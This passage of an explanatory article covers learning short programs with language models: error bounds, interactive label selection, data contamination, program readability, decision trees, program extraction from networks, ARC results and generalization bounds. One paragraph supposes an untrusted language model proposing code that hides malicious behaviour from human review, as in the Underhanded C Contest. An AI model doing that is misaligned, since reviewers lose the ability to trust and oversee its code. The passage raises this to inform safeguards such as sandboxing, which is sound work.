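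The advantage disappeared on the five standard tabular data sets that Singhal and colleagues tested, which included incomes, mushrooms and diabetes, again with 100 training and 100 held-out examples. LLM-PV was within two percentage points of the best standard method on each, but it beat every standard method only on mushrooms, with 72.2% against 70.8% for a random forest. Nobody knows a short exact rule for predicting someone's income, and there may not be one, so a program learner has no obvious advantage on such data.

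### What 200 examples certify

Singhal and colleagues prove that if k is large enough for at least one good proposal to be likely, the chosen program satisfies

err(h) ≤ ε + 2√(ln(4k/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of held-out examples. For five proposals, 100 held-out examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the second term is 0.35. Even if one proposal is perfect, the theorem allows the chosen program to err on 35% of cases.

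The simpler held-out bound, ln(k/δ)/m, is much tighter when the winning program makes no held-out errors, as is true of any program that computes the exact rule. It then bounds the error at 4.6%.

With 200 examples, the Occam bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Calculations by Singhal and colleagues imply a reference program of about 103 characters for ten-bit parity, and the bound on its error is 251%. Lowering the bound to 4.6% would take about 10,900 examples. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the held-out examples and does not depend on the program's length.

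A program that makes no errors on the 10,000 test examples has an error rate of at most 0.03%, with the same confidence. But someone with only 200 labelled examples cannot run that test.

### Measuring length with a language model

The Occam bound becomes more useful with a better code for programs. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, take the weights from a language model. Let P(f) be the probability that the model gives to program f before anyone draws the N random inputs for checking it. With probability at least 1−δ, every program that agrees with the target on all N inputs satisfies

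err(f) ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

The proof is the same as for the Occam bound, with P(f) in place of 2^(−L).

This amounts to measuring length in a different language. Two people with copies of the same model can use its probabilities to compress a program f to about −log₂ P(f) bits. Up to a constant, this is an upper bound on the program's Kolmogorov complexity conditional on the model. Common phrases such as `def f(x): return` take almost no bits, and a famous algorithm may compress to fewer bits than an obscure one with half as much code. The model may take up many gigabytes, but its size does not count towards the length because the model was fixed before the data was seen.

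The 40-character parity program needs 3,974 examples for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, but 369 are enough if a language model gives the program a probability of one in a million. The model cannot do much better than this for all 161,700 three-bit parities, because their probabilities must add up to at most one. A parity therefore needs at least 17.3 bits on average, which corresponds to the 332 examples needed by a learner restricted to these parities. A language model can save the bits used for Python's syntax, but not those needed to specify the three arbitrary positions.

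A learner can also show the model half of the data and use the probabilities it then assigns to programs as a prior for the other half. If the model gives a program a probability of one half, and the program makes no errors on 100 held-out examples, its error rate is at most 3.7% with 95% confidence.

### Choosing which examples to label

Chan and Cotterell mainly use their prior to reduce the number of labels their learner needs. The learner can choose an input and prompt the user for the correct output, as a spreadsheet program might prompt the user to reformat a particular name.

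The learner starts with 64 random unlabeled inputs and 64 programs from the language model. It groups programs that give the same outputs on all these inputs and weights the groups using the model's probabilities. It then looks for the input on which the groups disagree most and queries the correct output for that input. If programs with half the weight predict one output and those with the other half predict another, the answer provides one bit of information. The learner removes the programs that predicted the wrong output. When too few programs remain, it draws new ones from the model, with the answers so far in the prompt. It stops once one group has more than half the weight.

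Suppose that the target's group starts with weight w, no more than one half, and that every answer provides at least γ bits. The number of questions is then at most

(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2w)), rounded down, plus 1.

For w = 1/1000 and γ = 1, that is nine questions. Checking with 99% confidence that a single finished program has an error of at most 5% takes 93 labeled random examples.

This saving makes the error bound conditional on choosing the right group, because the learner gets labels only for the inputs it asks about. It chooses the wrong group whenever one with more prior weight than the target's group fits every answer. In LLM-PV, a bad prior keeps the search from finding a good program, which shows up in the held-out errors. Here, a bad prior can also make the learner stop early with a wrong program.

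This happened often in the experiments. Chan and Cotterell tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions. A program counted as correct only if a separate tool searched for counterexamples and found none. Starting from one example, the largest model scored 33.4%, compared with 25.0% for an agent that chose its own questions. The biggest improvement over the agent was 22 percentage points, for a model that started with ten examples, but one model did worse than the agent with both one and ten examples.

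With one starting example, between 34% and 63% of runs settled on a wrong program, depending on the model. In another 13% to 49%, no proposed program fitted the answers. Runs that returned a program had seen fewer than three examples on average. All six models were overconfident, as the group with the most initial weight was the right one much less often than its weight implied. A stronger model might not be overconfident.

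Asking questions still improved the results. With the largest model, the interactive method scored 34.2%, compared with 22.4% in the same set of runs for a version of propose-and-verify that drew 112 programs, kept those that fitted the one starting example and took the most common behaviour. The choice of questions mattered less, since asking the most informative questions instead of random ones saved only about one example per run, with similar accuracy.

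### What the model has already seen

A prior from a language model is valid only if the labels used to check the program did not influence the prior. This is hard to verify for public data, which may be in the model's training text. If the training text includes the held-out rows, the model may favour a program because it performs well on them, and then neither the held-out bound nor the bound with P(f) applies. The Occam bound based on characters of Python still applies, but it needs far more examples.

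Singhal and colleagues tried to disguise the rows of their tabular data by multiplying each column by a random number and adding another. For their string tasks, they generated random inputs, which a model is very unlikely to have seen.

The guarantee still holds if the language model has already seen the rule. In the published trace for primality, GPT-5-Thinking ended up with the Miller–Rabin test, which is in many textbooks and code libraries. Nobody could work out that algorithm from 100 labelled numbers, but the examples only had to suggest that the positive ones were prime. The result therefore shows how many examples it takes to recognise a known rule, and gives little evidence about learning rules that nobody has written down.

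Shifted primality is a partial test of this. Adding 47 makes the program only three characters longer, yet accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6% with GPT-5-Thinking and to 68.1% with Gemini-3.1-Pro. Evidently, how easily these models find a program doesn't depend only on its length in Python. Hidden parity is better evidence that the method can learn something new, because the positions were random and the model had to infer them from the examples.

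CodeARC takes its functions from public collections of programming problems. Chan and Cotterell used a version that hides the functions' names, but the models' training data may have included the code itself.

Unfamiliar languages are harder for these models too. Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco* (2026) attributes code models' difficulty with formally verifiable languages largely to a shortage of human-written examples. Feedback can partly make up for this shortage. According to ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’*, GPT-5 solved 39% of a set of exercises in Idris, a rare programming language, and about 60% with manuals and other documentation. When a researcher returned the compiler's error messages and allowed up to 20 attempts at each error, it solved 96%.

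Researchers can also easily count too few hypotheses when a language model does the searching. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Compiling Deterministic Structure into SLM Harnesses*, have a large model write prompts and code that help a small model solve arithmetic problems. The large model chooses one of three ways to handle each of k types of subtask, so they count about 3^k hypotheses. This count omits the many different prompts and programs the large model could write after seeing the examples. They report 99.3% accuracy from three training examples, but the same large model generated the training and test questions as variations on a seed question.

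### Whether this is still an alternative to neural networks

LLM-PV uses a neural network to search for the rule, but the rule itself is a program. SGD fails to find a hidden parity from 200 strings, but the language model that finds one was itself trained by SGD on a huge amount of text and code. Comparing the two methods by their 200 examples leaves out what the language model learned earlier. A learner without that knowledge would have to search the way Levin search does.

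The finished program runs without a neural network. Singhal and colleagues found that a chosen program took 0.22 seconds to label a new input, while GPT-5-Thinking took 54 seconds. Producing the program took about 2.1 seconds per training example, three times as long as training a network from scratch.

Other groups want to give neural networks a smaller role. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and the ARC reasoning puzzles, founded Ndea with Mike Knoop. Ndea originally planned to combine deep learning with program synthesis, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*. In April 2026, Ndea described its goal as "An alternative to Deep Learning itself", pursued with a method called symbolic descent.

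According to Summify's summary of a recorded talk by Chollet, Ndea wants to replace the fitted curves of deep learning with the most concise symbolic models that explain the data, in line with the MDL principle. Chollet expects such models to need much less data and to generalise better, and he distinguishes this work from code generation by language models. Ndea's aim is close to the original proposal for learning short programs, but the summary gives no measurements, and the search is still the difficult part. Symbolic descent would need some signal that a wrong program is getting closer to the right one, which hidden parity does not provide.

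In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a system that uses no neural networks. Hand-written pattern detectors guide its evolutionary search for programs that compress the examples well. AlexNot solves some ARC puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each, and does better when combined with a neural system. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic methods.

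A language model can also be part of the program itself. An episode of Ndea's program-synthesis podcast *Abstract Synthesis* features Gust Verbruggen of Microsoft's PROSE team. His system learns ordinary code for the parts of a task that depend only on the form of the text, and calls a pretrained model for the parts that depend on meaning. For example, a program that turns "Paris, 2019" into "France (2019)" could split the text with ordinary code and use the model only to find the country. Such a program can be short even when it uses more facts than a short program could store, but it cannot run without the neural network.

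## Whether people can read and check a learned program

The last part of the case for short programs is that the learner outputs source code, which people can inspect. But they may want quite different things from inspecting it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) finds the motives for interpretability diverse and sometimes at odds, and treats transparent models and after-the-fact explanations as competing ideas. For a learned program, three abilities are worth separating:

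- reading the rule, which means following what each step does
- predicting its output on an input, or a type of input, without running it
- proving that some property holds for every input

### Three rules compared

The three-position parity program allows all of these:

```python
def f(x): return (x[17]+x[41]+x[88])%2
```

A reader can understand the program at a glance and predict any output by looking at three bits of the input. The reader can also easily prove that flipping bit 17 always flips the label and that the 97 bits outside those three never matter. Establishing this by testing alone would require running the program on all 2^100 strings.

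A rule list is a chain of conditions in which the first match decides the answer. One well-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:       arrest
else if age is 21-23 and priors are 2-3:  arrest
else if priors are more than 3:        arrest
else:                                  no arrest
```

Anyone can apply this list by hand. Checking the few possible cases proves that an additional prior offence never changes the prediction from "arrest" to "no arrest". The list also explicitly gives different predictions for a 19-year-old man and a 19-year-old woman who both have no record, so a court that objects can see which condition to remove.

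The third rule is the Miller–Rabin primality test, which GPT-5-Thinking arrived at from labelled 100-digit numbers in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues. A standard version for odd numbers above 37 is:

```python
def f(n):
    d, s = n-1, 0
    while d%2 == 0: d, s = d//2, s+1
    for a in (2,3,5,7,11,13,17,19,23,29,31,37):
        x = pow(a, d, n)
        if x in (1, n-1): continue
        for _ in range(s-1):
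            x = x*x%n
            if x == n-1: break
        else: return 0
    return 1
```

The program starts with a^d, where d is the odd part of n−1, and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. If n is prime, a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n−1. The sequence must therefore start at 1 or include n−1. If it does neither for some a, n is not prime.

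Each line is ordinary arithmetic, but a reader who doesn't know this theorem could follow all of it without realising that the program tests for primes. No one can predict its answer for a typical 100-digit number without doing the calculation. The theorem proves that the answer 0 is always correct, but the answer 1 can be wrong because a composite number may pass for all twelve values of a. Mathematicians have shown that this never happens below about 3.2 × 10^23, but they can construct much larger composites that pass for every value on a fixed list.

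A version that draws its values of a at random doesn't have this weakness. At most a quarter of the possible values let any given composite pass, so the chance that twelve random values all let it pass is at most about one in 17 million. Both versions would almost certainly score 100% on 10,000 random test numbers, but someone reading the code can see the difference between them, which matters when someone else can choose the inputs.

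A much shorter program is obviously correct:

```python
def g(n): return all(n%d for d in range(2,n))
```

The shortest program tries every possible divisor, which takes about 10^100 divisions for a 100-digit prime. Here it is also the easiest to understand, and the other program is harder to follow because it has to be fast. The slow program is still useful as a specification, since a user can check that the two agree on every odd number from 39 to 100,000.

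### What source code adds to testing

Unit tests and stress tests need only inputs and outputs, so they work on a neural network too. Source code helps the tester choose which inputs to test. For example, someone who sees the fixed list in the primality program knows which composites to try.

Programs differ from networks most in how people can edit them. A user can adapt the primality program to the shifted task, which adds 47 to the input before testing it, by adding one line. Nobody knows which weights of a trained network to change for the same effect, and retraining the network may alter its other answers.

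Singhal and colleagues say people can also audit the record of the search. For primality, the record begins with simple rules about digits and digit sums, which fail. It then moves to remainders, which fit the training data well, and ends with Miller–Rabin. A reviewer can see which ideas the language model tried and how many errors each made. A learned program is also untrusted code, so outside controlled experiments they recommend using a sandbox (an isolated environment) and a restricted language.

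Proofs are harder to get because, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Restricting the language can avoid this problem. For example, the C coding rules of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ban recursion and require nearly every loop to have an upper limit on its iterations that a tool can confirm. A learner could search only programs that obey such rules, although some short programs would then become longer or be impossible to write.

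A proof also needs a precise statement to prove. Primality has a one-line definition, but nobody has one for "will be arrested again" or "this photograph shows a table". For these, people can prove only partial properties, such as the one about prior offences, and must rely on data for the rest.

Reading code is a weak safeguard if its author is hostile. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to hide malicious behaviour in code that looked innocent. Users face the same problem when a language model they don't trust proposes the programs.

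### Sparse trees and Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) makes the best-known case for models that people can read. Rudin objects to the usual alternative, which is to train a black box and then fit a simpler explanation to it. She argues that the explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always agreed with the black box could replace it. She also argues that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of offences. One of her examples is the rule list above, which is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used for the same prediction.

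Much of this research concerns sparse decision trees, which ask a few yes-or-no questions before reaching a leaf that gives the label. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, look for the tree of limited depth that minimises

(fraction of training errors) + λ × (number of leaves).

Adding a penalty of λ per leaf to a tree's error rate is close to the two-part code of minimum description length (MDL), except that it counts leaves instead of bits. If λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 examples, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than ten errors. In the cited research, people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand, and they preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. These ratings measure how easy a tree seems to understand, which may differ from how often readers notice its mistakes.

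Finding the best tree is also a search problem, and with 100 yes-or-no features and a depth of five, a full search could involve 3 × 10^11 subproblems. The traditional greedy method instead picks the question that best separates the labels at each step. According to research that Babbar and colleagues cite, this loses one or two percentage points of accuracy on average, and up to ten on some data sets. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches all combinations of questions near the top of the tree on the assumption that the choices below will be greedy. It then replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. On bicycle-rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and an earlier optimal method took about 1,000, with similar penalised test errors.

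Babbar and colleagues also prove that SPLIT can be almost perfect on some problems where a greedy tree does little better than guessing. Parity shows how a greedy tree can fail, because no single bit helps to separate the labels. But even an optimal tree for the parity of ten hidden positions needs 1,024 leaves, and few readers would recognise that it computes the same rule as one line of Python. Whether people can read a rule therefore depends partly on the language it is written in.

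The experiments by Singhal and colleagues on tabular data allow a direct comparison with black boxes. The table gives accuracy in percent for a single decision tree, for the Python programs that a language model proposed, and for the best of four methods whose output is hard to read (support vector machines, random forests, XGBoost and TabPFN):

| Data set | Decision tree | Python program | Best black box |
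|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 67.8 | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Mushrooms | 69.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Diabetes | 62.5 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| Pulsars | 89.1 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Chess endgames | 94.1 | 92.3 | 93.1 |

The tree was ten points behind on incomes and diabetes but beat every black box on chess. The small gaps between the Python programs and the best black box support Rudin's view on data of this kind. But the training sets were small, so the table does not show how readable models compare when data are plentiful. It also includes no images or text.

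Often many trees score nearly as well as the best one. Researchers call the set of all models that score this well the Rashomon set. On a set of credit applications, Babbar and colleagues found 528 trees whose penalised error was within one percentage point of the best. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes such a set as better in many ways than a single model, provided one can explore it efficiently. For example, a bank could choose a tree that avoids a variable it does not want to use. But the 528 trees use different rules to make similar predictions, so reading one of them explains how that tree makes predictions and does not establish why people repay loans.

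### Short programs that are hard to understand

A prior that favours short programs penalises comments and descriptive names. At 97 examples per character, a 30-character comment would add 2,910 examples to the number the Occam bound requires. The learner can easily avoid this by calculating the bound for the program without comments or descriptive names, then giving the user a commented version that computes the same function.

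A harder problem is that the shortest program may rely on a coincidence or a theorem that the reader doesn't know. In the cellular automaton task, bit i of the new string is x_{i−1} XOR (x_i OR x_{i+1}), with zeros beyond both ends, and the label is the parity of the new string. Most programmers would follow a loop that computes this directly. A shorter equivalent program counts the occurrences of "01" in the original string, adds the last bit, and returns the parity of the sum, without ever computing the new string.

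A proof connects the two. Modulo 2, a OR b equals a + b + ab. In the sum of all the new bits, each old bit therefore appears three times, except the first and last, which appear twice, and each adjacent pair of ones adds one more. The number of ones minus the number of such pairs is the number of blocks of consecutive ones, so the label is the number of blocks plus the first and last bits, modulo 2. Every block begins at a "01" unless it starts at the first position, so the number of blocks equals the count of "01" plus the first bit. The first bit now appears twice and cancels, leaving the count of "01" plus the last bit, modulo 2, which is what the short program computes.

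The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow considers an extreme case of this worry in *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023). He argues that if P were equal to NP and we had a fast algorithm for NP problems, people could find the smallest circuit for a problem such as the travelling salesman and "have no clue why that circuit works". Fellow complexity theorist Ryan Williams replied that they could then also find the shortest formal proof that the circuit is correct, or of any other true claim about it. The proof might be incomprehensible, but proof-assistant software such as Coq could check it.

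Fortnow and Williams can both be right, because Fortnow is talking about reading a circuit and Williams about proving things about it. Williams's approach requires that someone can state the claim formally and that a proof of manageable length exists. It would help more with a travelling-salesman circuit, which has a well-defined task, than with a circuit that recognises tables.

Fortnow concludes that people may need stronger systems that can explain their own answers. His example is a Hungarian obituary of the mathematician Vera Sós. Google Translate gave her male pronouns, while ChatGPT used female ones and, when he asked why, cited her first name. A reader asked how he knew this was the real reason. Fortnow answered that an overly simplified view of the system's reasoning was the best one could hope for. Rudin warns against this type of explanation, and it gives none of the assurance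 of a formal proof.

### Names and size

John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that an unlabelled variable is no easier to interpret than a neuron. To him, interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. He considers a small causal model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. The model looks easy to interpret, but its calculations never use the words "rain" or "sprinkler". If we replace these labels with random strings, the model works exactly as before, but nobody can tell what it is about.

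Likewise, `x[17]` means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what bit 17 records. Singhal and colleagues rescaled their tables, so a reader can follow the arithmetic of a threshold in one of the resulting programs but can't read it as a statement about anyone's age. In ordinary supervised learning, though, the people who collected the data can say what each column means. Wentworth's argument applies more strongly to the intermediate quantities that a program computes. If a language model names one of these `risk_score`, the reader still has to check that the name is accurate.

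A reviewer of the post agreed with its main point but found the title too strong, because the number of unlabelled parts also matters. A model with five unlabelled parts is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but nobody can interpret a model with a trillion or one with a quadrillion.

Some defenders of program synthesis answer that even very large symbolic models can be readable. The Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator are too big for any one person to understand completely, yet programmers can find and change the part they need. But people wrote this software for others to maintain, so they divided it into parts with meaningful names. A search that rewards only fit and brevity does not select for such a structure. Nobody has yet shown that a learner can produce a readable program of that size from data.

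### A simple learner with a complicated result

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He describes this argument as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. The algorithms for training and running transformers are already fairly simple, but the trained networks are extremely complicated.

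Part of his support comes from Shane Legg's theorem that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to some complexity must be about that complex itself. Putnam's construction of a sequence that defeats a given predictor shows why. A program for that sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is more complex than the predictor by at most a constant. A 1,000-bit predictor must therefore fail on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 1,000 bits.

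Wyeth also notes that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. This is true of the bits of a shortest program, but the program can still be readable. For example, a parity program is clear even though its hidden positions are incompressible. A program becomes hard to read when its rule contains millions of such arbitrary details.

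One commenter on the post asked whether a readable AI would have "tyres are usually black" in its source code. If so, the code would have to be enormous. If not, the code must be a learning algorithm that discovers such facts, as was already true of GPT-3. It therefore matters whether the learned rule or the learning algorithm is short. The Occam bound and the hope of reading the result both concern the learned rule, so a short learning algorithm guarantees neither the bound nor readability. Wyeth adds that an elegant algorithm isn't necessarily safe, since safety depends on what it optimises.

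### Building systems from readable parts

Some AI safety researchers nevertheless want to base whole systems on readable code. In a proposal called constructability, language models write an AI system as ordinary software, one small change at a time. Automated tests and human reviewers check each change before it is added. Supporters point to the chess engine Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020. Over one period it gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed about the same length.

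Their prototype shows how far perception is from this. It recognises one category of flower by combining small networks that each detect a part, such as petals. Its accuracy on a balanced test was below 80%, compared with 92% for a single small network trained in the usual way. They leave open whether plain code could ever match a system like AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself.

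Thane Ruthenis has a more ambitious plan to produce a readable model of the world, separate from any agent that might act on it. The main objection is that this would require a revolution in program induction (learning programs from data), or even a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis's side replies that a new approach can make an old problem much easier, just as the car made it possible to travel at 120 kilometres an hour without a revolution in horse breeding. Critics respond that program induction researchers have used layered, reusable representations for decades and already use neural networks, so it is unclear what the new approach would add. The car analogy does little to answer them without a working method.

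### Extracting programs from trained networks

The reverse route lets gradient training find the rule and then translates the network into code. In 2024, Michaud, Liao and colleagues, in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced an automatic method called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The method has four stages:

1. Train many networks and keep the simplest one that performs the task perfectly.
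2. Simplify its weights without changing what it computes.
3. Find the clusters that the hidden states form, and label each cluster with integers or bits. This turns the network into a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input.
4. Search for a short formula that reproduces the table, and write it as Python.

For the parity of a whole string, the hidden states might form two clusters, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". The table would then have four entries, and the formula `(state+bit)%2` reproduces all four.

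MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, and GPT-4, which wrote code from verbal descriptions of the tasks, solved 30. Both solved 19 of the tasks, only MIPS solved 13, only GPT-4 solved 11, and neither solved the remaining 19. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but MIPS used no human-written code as training data, so it cannot have copied its solutions from a library. All its networks were small, and the hidden states of large transformers do not cluster as neatly.

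*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extends this approach to small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those that transformer layers can perform. Researchers could already translate RASP programs into transformers, but recovering a compact program from a trained transformer was an open problem. The paper's method does this automatically for transformers trained on formal problems. The results show that transformers that still work on inputs longer than those in training can contain simple RASP programs.

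People can edit an extracted program and prove things about it as they can with any other program, and the Occam bound applies to it if the user fixed the language beforehand. Anyone who uses the program to explain the network must also check that the two agree, since a program that matches the network on every test may still differ from it on other inputs. Extraction also requires that the network has learned the rule, so it doesn't help with hidden parity when the trained network does no better than guessing.

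## What deep networks do better and which guarantees they have

Short programs do best on tasks like hidden parity and primality, whose exact rules take a few lines. As far as anyone knows, no such rules exist for recognising a table in a photograph, transcribing speech or continuing a sentence. Deep networks perform far better than other methods on these tasks. Networks also have guarantees, which use the same link between description length and error as those for programs.

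### Why images, speech and text resist short programs

A program for recognising tables could start by looking for a flat surface on legs. It would then need exceptions for tables with a single central column, tables under a cloth, and tables photographed from above with their legs hidden. It would also have to reject benches. Each exception makes the program longer, and many cases are matters of degree, since no exact height separates a low table from a stool. Speech also lacks fixed boundaries. The point at which listeners hear "pat" instead of "bat" depends on how fast the speaker is talking.

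Text often has no single correct next word. "She put the cup on the" can continue with "table", "shelf" or "floor", so a rule can at best give each word a sensible probability. Language models do this for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has about 50,000 tokens, so giving them all equal probability results in a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

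The simplest programs for text are tables of how often each token follows the preceding few. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, compared such tables with versions of GPT-2 that saw equally many preceding tokens. The figures are upper limits on the loss in bits per token, and they include a charge for the model's description length:

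| Preceding tokens used | Frequency table | Compressed GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | – | 7.6 |

A frequency table that predicts from two or more preceding tokens has to store so many combinations that its length outweighs any gain in accuracy. A neural network can reuse what it learns about one context in others. Frequency tables are crude programs, so a better short program may exist, but nobody has written one that predicts ordinary text as well as a large network does.

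The best rules we know for text are also very long. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes trained language models in about one bit per weight, far less than earlier methods needed. For a model with a billion weights, that is still 125 megabytes, more than three million times the length of the 40-character parity program, though a shorter description may exist.

This length reflects what the network has learned from the data, not just noise. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on several data sets of 5 billion tokens each. The networks trained on random strings and on endlessly repeating strings had short descriptions, because there was little to learn. The network trained on images had a longer description, and the one trained on text had the longest. Some of what a text model learns is presumably a large number of separate facts, which are as incompressible as the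 hidden positions of a parity. Lotfi and colleagues trained networks on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and others random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the networks forgot the random sequences much faster than the ones generated by formulas.

### Treating complexity as chance

Predicting probabilities also helps with processes that are too complicated to compute. Fortnow (2026) argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that much of the power of machine learning comes from this. He calls a distribution over strings sampleable if a fast procedure can produce strings with the right frequencies, and computable if a fast procedure can also work out the probability of each next symbol given any beginning. Suppose someone picks a random x and publishes f(x) followed by x, where f is a one-way function. Such strings are quick to produce, but predicting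 x from f(x) would require inverting f, so their distribution is sampleable but not computable.

A language model has to calculate next-token probabilities, so it can represent only computable distributions, even if the world's text comes from a distribution that can be sampled but not computed. In Fortnow's account, a network is a fast computation whose weights supply extra information from training. A hundred or so layers are too few for long calculations, but the network can get around this by writing down intermediate steps or running code. The network also never gives any output a probability of exactly zero.

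Fortnow's main theorem concerns a process that no fast procedure can predict, a pseudo-random generator that turns fresh 128-bit seeds into million-bit strings. With unlimited computing power, one could predict these strings with an average loss of only 128 bits each, whereas guessing each bit with even odds gives a loss of a million bits. He proves that any network that does at least as well as guessing on these strings must give almost exactly even odds.

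The proof uses the network's excess loss on a string, which is its loss minus the million bits of loss from guessing at even odds. By assumption, the average excess on the generator's strings is at most zero. The average must be nearly the same on truly random strings, because a fast procedure can calculate the excess and could otherwise use it to distinguish the two kinds of string, which no fast procedure can do. But on truly random strings, any departure from even odds raises the average loss, so the network can depart from even odds only very slightly.

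In a blog post about the paper, *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Fortnow compares this to a coin toss, which people treat as random because the physics is too complicated to work out. The theorem implies that networks cannot model such generators, but no other fast learner can predict them either. A learner that predicts probabilities can correctly give even odds, whereas one that must give definite labels will be wrong about half the time.

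Programs can output probabilities too, as they do in Solomonoff's predictor, so this is not an advantage of networks. The advantage of networks is that their loss changes smoothly with the weights, which lets SGD improve a forecast a little at a time. Fortnow's theorem does not establish whether training finds the best network. For hidden parity, the best network predicts every label correctly, and one that gives even odds has failed to learn the rule. Fortnow acknowledges that no efficient learner can always find the best network, since such a learner could break ciphers such as AES.

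### The ARC puzzles

Program search seemed likely to beat deep networks on François Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a rule specific to that puzzle, such as "mirror the grid", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) quotes Chollet's view that ARC "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique".

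Description length suits these puzzles well. *MADIL* (2025) uses a two-part code in which a grid of h rows and w columns takes h × w × log₂ 10 bits for its cells, which each have one of ten colours, plus a few bits for its size. Three output grids of 10 by 10 cells take about 1,000 bits. If the rule is "mirror the input", a program of a few dozen bits can produce all three from their inputs. Three examples are ample evidence for such a rule, so the hard part is finding the program. The winner of a public contest in 2020 tried combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles.

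Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, reached a similar score without searching through programs. Their system, CompressARC, trains a network of only 76,000 weights, initialised at random, on a single puzzle and no other data. It uses gradient descent to minimise an approximate description length, which combines the bits needed to specify the network's internal state with the bits needed to correct its output on the known grids. The system's answer is the network's output for the missing grid.

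CompressARC solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. Minimising description length can therefore work without program search or a large data set. However, some of the knowledge comes from the network's design, which, for example, treats the colours as interchangeable.

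Frontier language models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a verified score of 97.5% in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

The newer ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects any provider's model to the games in the same way. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and treats 62.7% as the one to compare with other models.

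These models learned from huge amounts of text and code, quite possibly including published ARC puzzles, while CompressARC learns from one puzzle. Their scores show that networks can solve such puzzles, but not that they can learn to from little data. The models may also be doing a kind of search. *ARC Prize 2025* suggests viewing a chain of reasoning as a program in natural language. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

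### How a model with billions of weights gets a bound

If the loss on any single token is at most about 18 bits, a held-out test on a million independent tokens can estimate a finished network's average loss to within 0.03 bits with 99% confidence. But the test does not explain why a model with hundreds of times more weights than training documents can predict new text at all.

To explain that, researchers describe the trained network in as few bits as they can and apply the square-root form of the Occam bound, multiplying the square root by Δ, the range of the loss. A language model's loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) therefore mixes the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over all tokens. If the uniform distribution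 gets 10% of the weight, GPT-2's loss is at most 19 bits.

They treated whole documents as the independent examples and calculated the first bounds for language models that were better than guessing. To make the description short enough, they generated the starting weights and a set of directions from a random seed, and trained only a short list of numbers that said how far to move in each direction. Anyone with the seed and the list can rebuild the network. The table gives the results for GPT-2 with 124 million weights, in bits per token:

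| Model | Guaranteed loss | Measured loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
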